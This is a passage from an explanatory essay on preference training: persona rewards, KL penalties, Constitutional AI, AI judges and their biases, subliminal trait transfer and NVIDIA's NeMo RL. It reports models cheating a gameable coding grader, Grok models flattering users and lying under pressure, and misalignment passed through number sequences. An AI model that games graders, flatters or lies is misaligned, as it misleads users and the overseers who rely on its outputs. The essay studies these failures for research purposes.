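Bogdanovici predicts in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that a model kept from mentioning goblins will start using another stylistic marker. This would be a serious objection if OpenAI had only filtered words, because a reward for whimsical imagery could push the model towards mentioning badgers instead. The objection is weaker because OpenAI also removed the reward, though the company doesn't say what, if anything, replaced it.

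Developers could also try to confine a personality while training it. An ordinary KL penalty restrains the model under the training prompt, where the developer wants it to change. Zhao and colleagues instead applied the penalty only to the model's answers under the default prompt. With this change, the share of answers mentioning goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts and rose slightly under the training prompt, from 56.0% to 61.0%.

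They also tried this in reinforcement learning on programming problems, with a grader that the model could trick.

| Training method | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on default behaviour | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Both penalties practically eliminated cheating. The new one seems to keep more of the improvement in correct solutions, but this advantage is uncertain because results varied by several points between training runs. The model trained without a penalty cheated 53.6% of the time even when the prompt told it not to, which is another reason to doubt that an instruction like the one in Codex is enough.

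### What OpenAI doesn't disclose

OpenAI doesn't say what produced the Nerdy reward. Mother Jones describes human evaluators ranking the answers, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention any. The reward might equally have come from an AI judge that compared answers with the Nerdy prompt, or from a rule. OpenAI writes that it gave the high rewards "unknowingly", so presumably nobody wrote a rule to reward goblins, though a rule meant for something else could have favoured them by accident.

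The best repair would depend on where the reward came from. If annotators liked whimsy, OpenAI could change their instructions or add examples in which the plain answer wins. If an AI judge scored answers as more playful because they mentioned goblins, OpenAI could rewrite the judge's criteria. If the reward was a rule, preference data didn't cause the goblins, although they could have spread between personalities in the same way.

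Bogdanovici also points out that OpenAI gives no confidence intervals and doesn't estimate how much the prompt, the reward and the reused data each contributed. Separating their effects would take more training runs, such as one with the reward but no reused answers and another with the reused answers but no reward. OpenAI has good evidence that the habit started with the reward, but weaker evidence that it then spread through reused data, since finding goblins in GPT-5.5's data doesn't show how much they changed the model.

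### Behaviours harder to count than a word

*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on LessWrong, compares the goblins to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that pursues paperclip production at the expense of everything else. It acknowledges that the catastrophic version needs further ingredients, such as autonomous goals and the pursuit of resources, but argues that the basic dynamic has now appeared in a real product. The comparison works for Nerdy, where mentioning goblins was a shortcut to reward, but it fits the other personalities badly, because mentioning goblins earned no Nerdy reward there. The habit carried over to them from Nerdy, with no sign that the model was pursuing a goal.

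An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a broader behaviour, such as flattery, could spread further than the goblins did. They trained models under persona prompts to praise users who had solved an arithmetic problem correctly, then measured how often the models confirmed wrong solutions. The models did so 67.1% of the time under the training prompt and 46.1% under others, a much smaller gap than for goblins. But the paper doesn't give the rate before training, and small models may already have agreed with many wrong solutions.

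Good behaviour can transfer too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and did better on tests of deception and harmful advice in areas outside its training. OpenAI reports that this happened even when the training covered only one domain. A developer who prevented all transfer between settings would lose this benefit.

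An overused word differs from flattery mainly in how easy it is to detect. OpenAI could search for "goblin" and count every use, but finding flattery requires a person or an AI judge, and either will make mistakes. Suppose flattery rises from 0.1% of answers to 0.275%, the same 175% increase as for "goblin" after GPT-5.1. A judge that catches every case but also wrongly flags 2% of normal answers would report a rise from about 2.10% to 2.27%, an increase of only 8%, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise. Filtering the training data would be just as difficult, because the judge would discard far more normal answers than flattering ones.

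The November investigation began because users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Overfamiliarity is hard to count, and OpenAI looked for particular words. Its post explains the goblins but not whether the same reward, or another one, had made the model overfamiliar.

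## What changes when an AI model gives the feedback

The Nerdy reward may have come from an AI judge, though OpenAI hasn't said so. When a model judges the answers, the labels reflect its habits instead of those of human annotators. Anthropic pioneered this approach partly because its annotators had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation.

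### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced annotators' judgements of harm with a model's judgements, based on 16 written principles, but kept human judgements of helpfulness.

The first stage produces example answers. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would comply with most requests. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told it to point out what was harmful in that answer, using an instruction based on a randomly chosen principle, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, about 42,000 written by people and the rest by a model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, along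 with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests to keep the new model useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, which has usually had only pretraining, receives the conversation, one of the principles and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle favors the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers used the probabilities the feedback model assigned to A and B as the label, so a close call might count as 60/40 instead of a win for one answer. They combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a single reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

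Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The new models were also almost never evasive. But some of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer an answer that explained the model's objections over an evasive one that was equally harmless. It had asked the people who labelled the older model's training data only to choose the more harmless answer. A model trained on human labels collected under the new instructions would have been a fairer comparison.

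The method also introduced a new problem. With too much training, the models became harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea and then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were.

Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually ended up nearly certain, so they also restricted these labels to between 40% and 60%. Under Bradley-Terry, a 99% preference implies a reward gap of 4.6, while a 60% preference implies a gap of only 0.4. The restriction made the trained model's answers less extreme. The researchers judged both changes mainly by reading the answers, so it isn't clear how much each one helped.

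### AI labels compared with human labels

Constitutional AI changed several things at once. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one set of models on human labels and another on labels from the large language model PaLM 2 L, then had human evaluators judge the results.

| Human evaluators' verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
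|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be chance, and evaluators who saw both models' summaries side by side split evenly. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and after adjusting for length, the 73% and 71% fell to 61% and 59%. The supervised model's replies were harmless 64% of the time.

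Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. On summaries, the AI labels matched human preferences 78% of the time, while people agreed with each other an estimated 73 to 77% of the time. The 78% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which the human annotator was confident.

Researchers also tried training without a reward model, using a language model to score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries 60% of the time over those of a similar model trained with a reward model.

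### AI judges at xAI

Since then, AI feedback has grown from choosing the better of two answers to scoring answers against detailed rubrics. Lambert explains that this extends reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program cannot check.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a recent use. A language model rates how severe a piece of undesirable behaviour is, and training lowers the reward accordingly. xAI applies this penalty both in scenarios designed to provoke a particular behaviour and across a range of other tasks.

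xAI's previous model, Grok 4.1, relied on AI judges for more than penalties. In a release statement reproduced in OODA Loop's *Grok 4.1*, xAI wrote that it had used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models" to optimise the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the resulting model was about three times as likely as Grok 4 to adopt a user's wrong answer and lied slightly more often under pressure.

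| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer after a wrong suggestion | 7% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
| Lies under pressure | 43% | 46–49% | 27% |
| Changes its answer to suit the user's opinion | 36% | – | 35–38% |
| Validates a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |

(The ranges cover different modes of the same model.)

xAI doesn't give a cause for Grok 4.1's regression. Its reinforcement learning used human feedback and automatically checkable rewards as well as AI graders, so the increase in sycophancy can't be pinned on the graders. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggested that greater empathy might have brought more sycophancy with it. That is plausible for a model designed to be emotionally engaging, but xAI reports no experiment that would test it. The model card does say that training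 against sycophancy reduced it, presumably compared with the same model before that training, since the released version did worse than Grok 4.

Grok 4.20 reversed the increase on the test with wrong suggestions, but did only about as well as Grok 4 on the test involving opinions. The opinion test takes a real question, such as what the model thinks of UFO sightings, adds that the user does or doesn't believe in aliens, and checks whether the two answers differ substantially. Perhaps xAI's training worked better on factual errors than on opinions. Some differences between the answers may also be reasonable, since a believer and a sceptic might need different explanations.

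xAI does explain another regression. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of tests, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes this to the model having become better at following system prompts.

### Why use an AI judge at all?

Besides costing less, AI feedback relies on written principles, which are easier to inspect and revise than labels. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them, but nobody can usefully read 182,831 labels. If human annotators have been rewarding hedged answers, as may have happened with InstructGPT, the developer has to write new instructions and pay for new labels. With an AI judge, the developer can edit a principle and relabel the same answers.

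A judge that reports probabilities also gives the same verdict each time it sees the same input, unlike some of the annotators in PRISM. However, a single judge's quirks affect every label, whereas some of the quirks of a thousand annotators cancel out.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that AI feedback might also avoid annotators' bias towards agreement. For example, a model may correctly reject the claim that muscle can turn into fat when an annotator would accept it. The evidence so far is mixed. Best-of-N selection with Starling-RM, which was trained on AI comparisons, reduced sycophancy, but the commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges strongly favoured sycophantic answers. These judges may have picked up the bias from human preferences, which most commercial models are trained on. Anthropic's original feedback model had usually only been pretrained, so it had less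 opportunity to learn the bias.

### Judges that favour their relatives

AI judges tend to prefer their own answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that they can also favor answers from models that have learned from them.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. Then the three large models judged the smaller ones, called students, against each other on two standard sets of questions. To measure favouritism between two judges, the researchers compared the win rate $W_{\text{own}}$ that a judge gave its own student with the average $\bar W$ of the two judges' win rates for that student:

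$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar W}{\bar W}$$

The leakage score is the mean of this quantity over the two students. If each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge's student 38%, then $\bar W$ is 50% and the score is 24%. The researchers found a similar score for GPT-4o and Gemini with the smaller type of student, a version of Mistral 7B. They then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

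| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One trained on the other's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

These students were trained to copy full answers. When the large models only chose between pairs of answers and the students trained on those choices with DPO, the score was 5.2%. Students therefore seem to pick up a judge's preferences less from comparisons than from written answers. A developer who uses the same judge for training and release testing should still expect the test to overstate the improvement.

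When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did little or no better than guessing, so they weren't knowingly rewarding their students. The answers did contain recognisable traces of their origin, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a different Gemini model as judge, rewriting answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

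The leakage score compares the judges only with each other, so it doesn't show which judge was closer to human opinion. Favouritism also wasn't universal, since the score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero for both types of student.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A classifier can detect style, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They published a fuller account in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

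Researchers told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect.

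Training on another model's outputs also passed on misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes it broadly misaligned, and had it generate number sequences. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the remaining sequences. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate in the control models. For a student trained on reasoning about school mathematics instead, the rate was about 8%, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment.

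The transfer worked only when teacher and student had the same base model, or base models that behaved alike. A theorem in the paper helps explain this. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights a small step in some direction. If a student with the same starting weights takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any input, its weights can't move against that direction and will almost always move partly along it. A student with different starting weights can match the same outputs through unrelated changes to its weights.

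According to Scientific American, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering missed some references to the traits. The traits' failure to transfer between different base models is good evidence against this, because another model should also be able to pick up a leftover reference to owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) raises a different challenge. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The effect has been most reliable in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose workings OpenAI doesn't disclose. The theorem applies to neural networks in general, but it covers only a small training step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be in practice.

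All of these students imitated text their teacher had written. A model does this in the first stage of Constitutional AI, but not when it learns from a judge. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's choices alone could carry a trait. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. Another copy scored each sequence by how much more likely it would be to write that sequence if told that it loved cats. The highest- and lowest-scoring sequences became a preference pair.

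After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. With the winners and losers reversed, it was 7.9 points lower than the control's. Results for other animals were less consistent, and the effect was weakest for pandas.

The experiment shows that one choice per pair can be enough to transmit a preference. But its scoring rule was designed to select sequences that a cat-loving model would write, and it needed access to the judge's internal probabilities. A judge that only picks the better answer may transmit much less. The condition about base models is only partly reassuring, though, because a company that uses its own models as judges may well meet it.

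This is also relevant to OpenAI's attempt to remove the goblins by filtering out training data with creature words. If the remaining answers came from a model with the same habit and a matching base model, training on them could in principle still pass on some of the habit. Nobody has shown that this happened.

### Swapping the order of the answers

Bias towards an answer's position is much easier to detect. Suppose a developer shows a judge 1,000 pairs of answers, always with the new model's answer first, and the judge prefers the new model in 615 of them. The developer then shows the same pairs in the opposite order, and the judge prefers the new model in only 315. If the judge never favours the second position, its choices break down as follows:

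| Judge's choice across both orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| New model both times | 315 |
| Old model both times | 385 |
| Whichever answer came first | 300 |

The new model won 315 pairs even from second place, and the old model won $1{,}000 - 615 = 385$ from second place. Position decided the other 300. Averaged over both orders, the new model wins 46.5% of the time, or 45% if the developer drops the 300 inconsistent pairs, so it did slightly worse than the old model despite first appearing clearly better.

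Lee and colleagues found position bias in all three sizes of PaLM 2. When the two responses were swapped, the largest model still chose the same position for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so for 56%, nearly always the second. A developer therefore has to test each judge instead of applying a standard correction. Lee and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, which doubles the number of judgements but is still far cheaper than hiring people.

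When the answers appear in random order, position bias mostly adds noise to the training labels. It does more damage when position correlates with another feature of the answers, for example if a script always puts the longer answer first.

Swapping the order of the two answers can't reveal a judge's bias toward long answers or its own style, because a judge with either bias will make the same choice in both orders. To correct for length, developers can use the adjustment that Lee and colleagues applied to human evaluators' choices. They modelled how an answer's chance of winning depended on the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then estimated that chance for answers of equal length.

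### Several judges, clearer rules and human checks

Using judges from several model families should help with self-preference. If three judges each make independent mistakes on 20% of pairs, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. The near-zero leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may mean that these two judges have similar preferences, in which case using both would help less than expected from models made by different companies. Developers should measure how often the judges make the same errors before relying on a vote.

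A judge from another model family should also block the known route for subliminal learning, provided that the base models really differ. Model names aren't a reliable guide to this either, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they started from the same weights. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a control that would help developers test for subliminal learning directly. It trains two students from the same weights on the same prompts, with judges that differ only in their favourite animal. Changes that reinforcement learning would cause regardless of the judge's trait should appear in both students, so the difference between the students shows the trait's effect.

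Spelling out the intended standard in a rubric doesn't always help an AI judge apply it. In Lee's study, more detailed instructions raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and made almost no difference on helpfulness. A rubric also can't easily prevent a preference that the judge shows no sign of detecting. When Li and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4's bias towards its student models through the prompt, their measure of bias rose from 17.8 to 18.3. Adjusting the judge's scores afterwards, using a separate set of examples, reduced it to 7.3.

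They could measure this only because they had human labels for the same answers, which is a good reason for developers to keep checking a sample by hand. With 400 randomly chosen pairs and 80% agreement between the judge and people, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The developer also needs to see which answers win when the judge is wrong, because two judges could both agree with people 80% of the time even though one's errors might be scattered at random while the other's always favour the more flattering answer.

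Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the standard for decisions in medicine, law and employment. But even an expert would find nothing wrong with the number sequences that passed a preference for owls from one model to another. Cloud and colleagues therefore suggest that safety evaluations should also examine where models and their training data came from.

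## Preference training with NVIDIA NeMo

Outsiders can't rerun the training that went wrong at OpenAI, Meta or Cursor, but NVIDIA publishes its training software and much of the data behind its Nemotron models. Its NeMo tools therefore give a good view of the controls a developer has over a preference-training run and the problems those controls don't prevent.

### NeMo RL and NeMo Gym

The NeMo Framework is an open-source collection of software for training language, image and speech models. NVIDIA is splitting what used to be one large package into separate libraries. The two that matter most for preference training are NeMo RL, which does the training, and NeMo Gym, which supplies environments. Each environment combines a set of tasks with a way of scoring attempts at them, such as a program or an AI judge. Developers can also use the environments to test a model, and NVIDIA has separate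 libraries for evaluating models (NeMo Evaluator) and adding safeguards to a chatbot (NeMo Guardrails).

Older guides may refer to NeMo-Aligner, the predecessor of NeMo RL. NVIDIA used NeMo-Aligner to train the chat and reward versions of Nemotron-4 340B. It stopped maintaining the tool on 15 May 2025, archived the code that November, and now recommends NeMo RL.

NVIDIA released version 0.6.0 of NeMo RL on 30 April 2026, and its newer documentation covers version 0.7.0. NVIDIA lists DPO, PPO, GRPO and reward-model training among the methods that version 0.7.0 supports. NeMo Gym has also reached version 0.7.0, which added a sycophancy test called False Statement Judge and environments for training models to act as judges, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. NeMo Gym 0.6.0 had added questions about social bias, with separate scores for whether an answer is correct and whether its explanation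 relies on stereotypes.

### Three sources of reward

NVIDIA offers three ready-made training steps. NVIDIA's *Reinforcement Learning Steps* explains that all three start from a model that has already been fine-tuned with supervision. They differ in where the reward comes from.

| Step | Source of the reward | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed preference pairs | Prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer |
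| RLHF | A learned reward model or an AI judge | Prompts and the model that scores the answers |
| RLVR | A program | Prompts with known answers, tests or another means of checking |

NVIDIA's *Choose an RL Alignment Step* recommends choosing an alignment step based on the kind of reward available, so a developer who has only preference pairs should use DPO.

The name RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is misleading for the step described in NVIDIA's *rl/nemo_rl/rlhf*, which trains the policy with GRPO using rewards from an AI judge, called a "generative reward model". The default judge is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model from Meta with only a billion parameters, which NVIDIA presumably expects developers to replace. Developers who keep it collect no human feedback, and the only human preferences involved are whatever traces Meta's training left in the judge.

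NVIDIA used human preferences to train a judge model, which then guided the training of Nemotron 3 Nano. According to Nemotron's technical report (2025), the judge was a 235-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series that NVIDIA trained on its own HelpSteer3 comparisons, some public votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety examples. Given a conversation and two possible replies, the judge rates each reply for helpfulness and ranks the two. It applied the preferences learned from a fixed set of human comparisons to the new answers Nemotron generated during training. If the annotators favoured jargon, Nemotron could learn to use it through the judge's ratings, even if no annotator ever read a Nemotron answer.

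Verifiable rewards don't depend on taste, but someone still has to write the scoring rule. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* gives an example for an assistant that turns requests into tool calls written in JSON, a standard data format. Output that isn't valid JSON scores −1. A valid call gets 0.4 for choosing the right tool, up to 0.4 for the right arguments and 0.2 for running safely.

Suppose a user asks for a meeting with Alex and the address book contains two people called Alex. A reply asking which Alex the user means isn't valid JSON, so it scores −1. A harmless call to the wrong tool with the wrong arguments scores 0.2. Training with this function would discourage clarifying questions in every situation, the opposite of the problem Cursor had with Composer. NVIDIA offers the function as a simple starting point and tells developers to compare its scores with their own judgement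 before training, but that comparison won't reveal the problem if none of the requests in the training set is ambiguous.

### The people behind HelpSteer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA built HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 pairs of answers. More than 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and NVIDIA brought in up to two more when the raters disagreed. In a later addition, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators compared the two answers in each pair directly and explained their choice in writing.

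*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with over 40,000 comparisons, and adds programming, science and languages other than English. NVIDIA used specialist annotators for these subjects, which was a sensible change because people who can't program tend to judge code by how confident the explanation sounds.

NVIDIA reports high agreement between annotators. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.8 for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and close to 0.9 for the later preference labels. However, NVIDIA calculated these figures after keeping only the three ratings closest to one another for each item and dropping items on which even those three were far apart. This filtering inevitably raises agreement, so the figures are a poor guide to how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

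NVIDIA's selection of the three closest ratings can also make a divided opinion look like a clear one. Suppose five annotators score a comparison −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The average is 0.2, almost a tie, but the three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67, a clear win for the second answer. Dropping the other two ratings improves the dataset if those annotators were careless, but if they belonged to a group with different tastes, it removes the only sign that the group exists.

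Rating several qualities separately lets the developer see how much each one counts. In the weighting NVIDIA published for its Nemotron-4 340B reward model, correctness had a weight of +0.74 and verbosity −0.33, so between two answers with equal ratings on everything else, the wordier one scored lower. A reward model trained only on which answer was preferred has no such visible weight for length. However, the negative weight also counts against an answer that is long because the question needed it.

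### Preparing the data and the reward

NeMo RL stores a comparison as a prompt and two answers, with rank 0 for the preferred answer and rank 1 for the other. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL*, the guide for version 0.7.0, lists HelpSteer3 as one of two datasets with built-in support. HelpSteer3's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred an answer and why, but the ranked format has no field for either, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

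Developers can supply several validation sets, which NeMo RL scores separately and logs under their own names. One set could contain only false claims by users, another only requests the model should refuse, and a third only pairs in which the plain answer is better than the one full of bold type. Separate scores can show that the new model got worse on one of these sets, which a single average over all the data could hide.

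The easiest way to get a validation set is to hold back part of the training data, and an example in NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* holds back 5%. Such a set can detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not bias in the labels, because the same annotators produced both parts. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour lists will score well on held-back pairs if the annotators favoured lists too.

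A developer taking the RLHF route can also train a reward model from scratch. NVIDIA's guide for version 0.4.0, *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, covers Bradley-Terry reward models and shows how to use them in GRPO. Before using a reward model in GRPO, the developer should find out what it gets wrong. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that the best reward models trained on HelpSteer3 were right on 82.4% of RM-Bench, which includes wrong answers with better formatting than the right ones, and on 73.7% of JudgeBench, which focuses on hard questions with checkable answers. Outside researchers wrote both tests, but NVIDIA ran them. A model that scores 82.4% still chooses the wrong answer more than one time in six, and those errors could mostly favour the same kind of answer.

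NVIDIA also recommends scoring 50 to 100 outputs with the reward function and checking the results by hand before training. This will catch gross mistakes, but a fault that affects 1% of outputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. The outputs also come from a model that hasn't yet trained on the reward, so they may contain few of the answers that exploit it. Meta's chatbot presumably said few needless goodbyes before training rewarded them. The same check on outputs from partway through training would be more informative.

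### What GRPO does with the scores

In NVIDIA's RLHF step, the policy generates eight answers to each prompt by default, and the judge scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and, in its standard form, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes each answer more or less likely.

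This division makes training more stable, but it also magnifies trifles. Suppose a group has just four answers, with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 4. The last answer's advantage is

$$\frac{4-1}{1.73} \approx 1.73.$$

Now suppose that all four answers are good and the judge gives them 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.04. The mean is 3.01, the standard deviation is 0.0173, and the last answer's advantage is again 1.73. Training therefore reinforces whatever earned the extra 0.04, perhaps an exclamation mark, as strongly as it would reinforce success over failure. Over many prompts, random differences roughly cancel out, but the effect of a consistent bias in the judge accumulates. NVIDIA tells developers to track the variance of the reward, which would show that the scores have bunched together but not what causes the remaining differences.

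GRPO also limits the size of each update, using the same clipping as PPO. This prevents sudden large changes, but repeated changes in the same direction still accumulate. For example, ten steps that each raise a probability by 20% multiply it by about six.

### The KL penalty on a rare prompt

NeMo RL limits drift mainly through a KL penalty against the reference model, but a developer watching the average KL divergence could still miss a large change on a small group of prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand comes from a user with some recognisable trait, and training raises the rate of a certain bad behaviour on these prompts from 1% of answers to nearly all of them. The KL divergence on those prompts is about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. This adds only about 0.0046 to the average over all prompts, which would be too small to notice among the graph's ordinary fluctuations.

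The penalty itself doesn't do much better. With β = 0.05, it subtracts about $0.05\times 4.6 = 0.23$ points of reward on each affected prompt, so the change increases the net reward whenever the bad behaviour adds more than that. This is consistent with what happened to the therapy chatbot, which changed completely for the 2% of users who rewarded it.

When reward hacking appears, NVIDIA recommends raising the KL penalty, lowering the learning rate, or adding reward clipping, which caps the reward an answer can receive. A higher KL penalty subtracts more reward for the same departure from the reference model, so it can work if the hack adds only a little reward. A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, which gives the developer more time to notice the problem, but training still rewards the hack.

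Reward clipping may do less than expected with GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose honest answers score 4 and answers that exploit the judge score 9. A cap at 5 cuts the gap from 5 points to 1, but in a group that contains only these two kinds of answer, the division restores the original advantages exactly. The cap has no effect on them until it reaches 4, where both kinds score the same, and a cap that low may also erase the difference between good and excellent answers.

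All three measures can be worth trying during a run as stopgaps, but none of them makes the judge give the honest answer a higher score. Cursor stopped its broken tool calls by changing the reward for them, and a developer using NeMo would usually have to change the reward too, by correcting the judge, its instructions or the labels it was trained on.

### Controlling length

Length is the easiest side effect to measure, and NeMo RL has several settings for it.

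One of them, overlong filtering, is off by default. It leaves an answer out of the training loss if the answer reaches the maximum length without finishing, so that a promising proof doesn't count as a failure just because it ran out of room. NVIDIA suggests it for tasks such as long mathematical reasoning. The setting partly resembles Cursor's original rule for broken tool calls. A finished wrong answer counts against the model, while an unfinished one has no direct effect. On problems the model usually gets wrong, training could therefore make answers that run past the limit relatively more likely. NVIDIA doesn't report this happening, but anyone who turns the filter on should plot the share of unfinished answers.

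NeMo RL can instead subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer exceeds a set length, as NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.reward_functions* describes. This discourages extremely long answers but not ordinary padding, because an answer padded from 200 tokens to 400 is still far below any sensible limit.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for every token would discourage padding but can also teach the model to hardly answer. Suppose a thorough answer gets a reward of 1, a nearly empty one gets 0.1, and each token reduces the reward by 0.001. A thorough answer of 1,000 tokens then has a net reward of 0, while a nearly empty one of 10 tokens has 0.09. Scaling a positive reward down for length, instead of subtracting from it, makes this less likely because a poor answer has little reward to start with. NVIDIA's *NeMo RL Documentation* includes a separate guide to length penalties for GRPO, which lists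 binary rewards as a requirement. Those penalties therefore suit tasks that an answer either passes or fails, not conversations that a judge grades on a scale.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. The developer tells NeMo RL which metric to track for checkpointing and on which validation set. This setting can determine which version of the model the developer releases. If the metric is the judge's average reward, the choice will favour the checkpoint that has best learned to get high scores from the judge.

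NVIDIA warns developers not to rely on average reward alone, but to track KL drift, response length and performance on held-out tasks as well. It recommends reading sample outputs at every checkpoint to catch cases where the reward improves while real quality gets worse. It also advises keeping earlier versions so that developers can roll back, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

NVIDIA's example DPO run uses the loss on a validation set as its metric. That loss can improve while the model becomes less likely to give the answers people preferred.

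### How the preferred answer can become rarer

The DPO loss compares how much the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers have changed since the start of training, and it falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. This can happen when the preferred answer's probability rises, but also when both probabilities fall and the rejected answer's falls faster. In the second case, some other answer must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

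Here is an invented example. Someone asks a chatbot whether they can stop taking their prescribed tablets. The model has three possible answers:

- A: "No, talk to your doctor first."
- B: "No."
- C: "Yes, if you're feeling better."

Annotators compare A with B and correctly prefer A. Nobody thinks to include C. With β = 0.1, two very different models can result:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
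| Before training | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Intended result | 85.7% | 4.3% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Unintended result | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.55 |

In both trained models, A is 20 times as likely as B, so the loss is the same, but the second model tells most people to stop taking their medicine. Every label in the dataset was right, and the validation loss on similar pairs would look equally good for both models.

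Training might produce the unintended result because it can't adjust one answer in isolation. A and B are both refusals and are similar inside the network, so changing the weights to make B less likely tends to make A less likely too. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a rival open-source library, confirms that DPO typically widens the gap by making the rejected answer less likely rather than the preferred one more likely.

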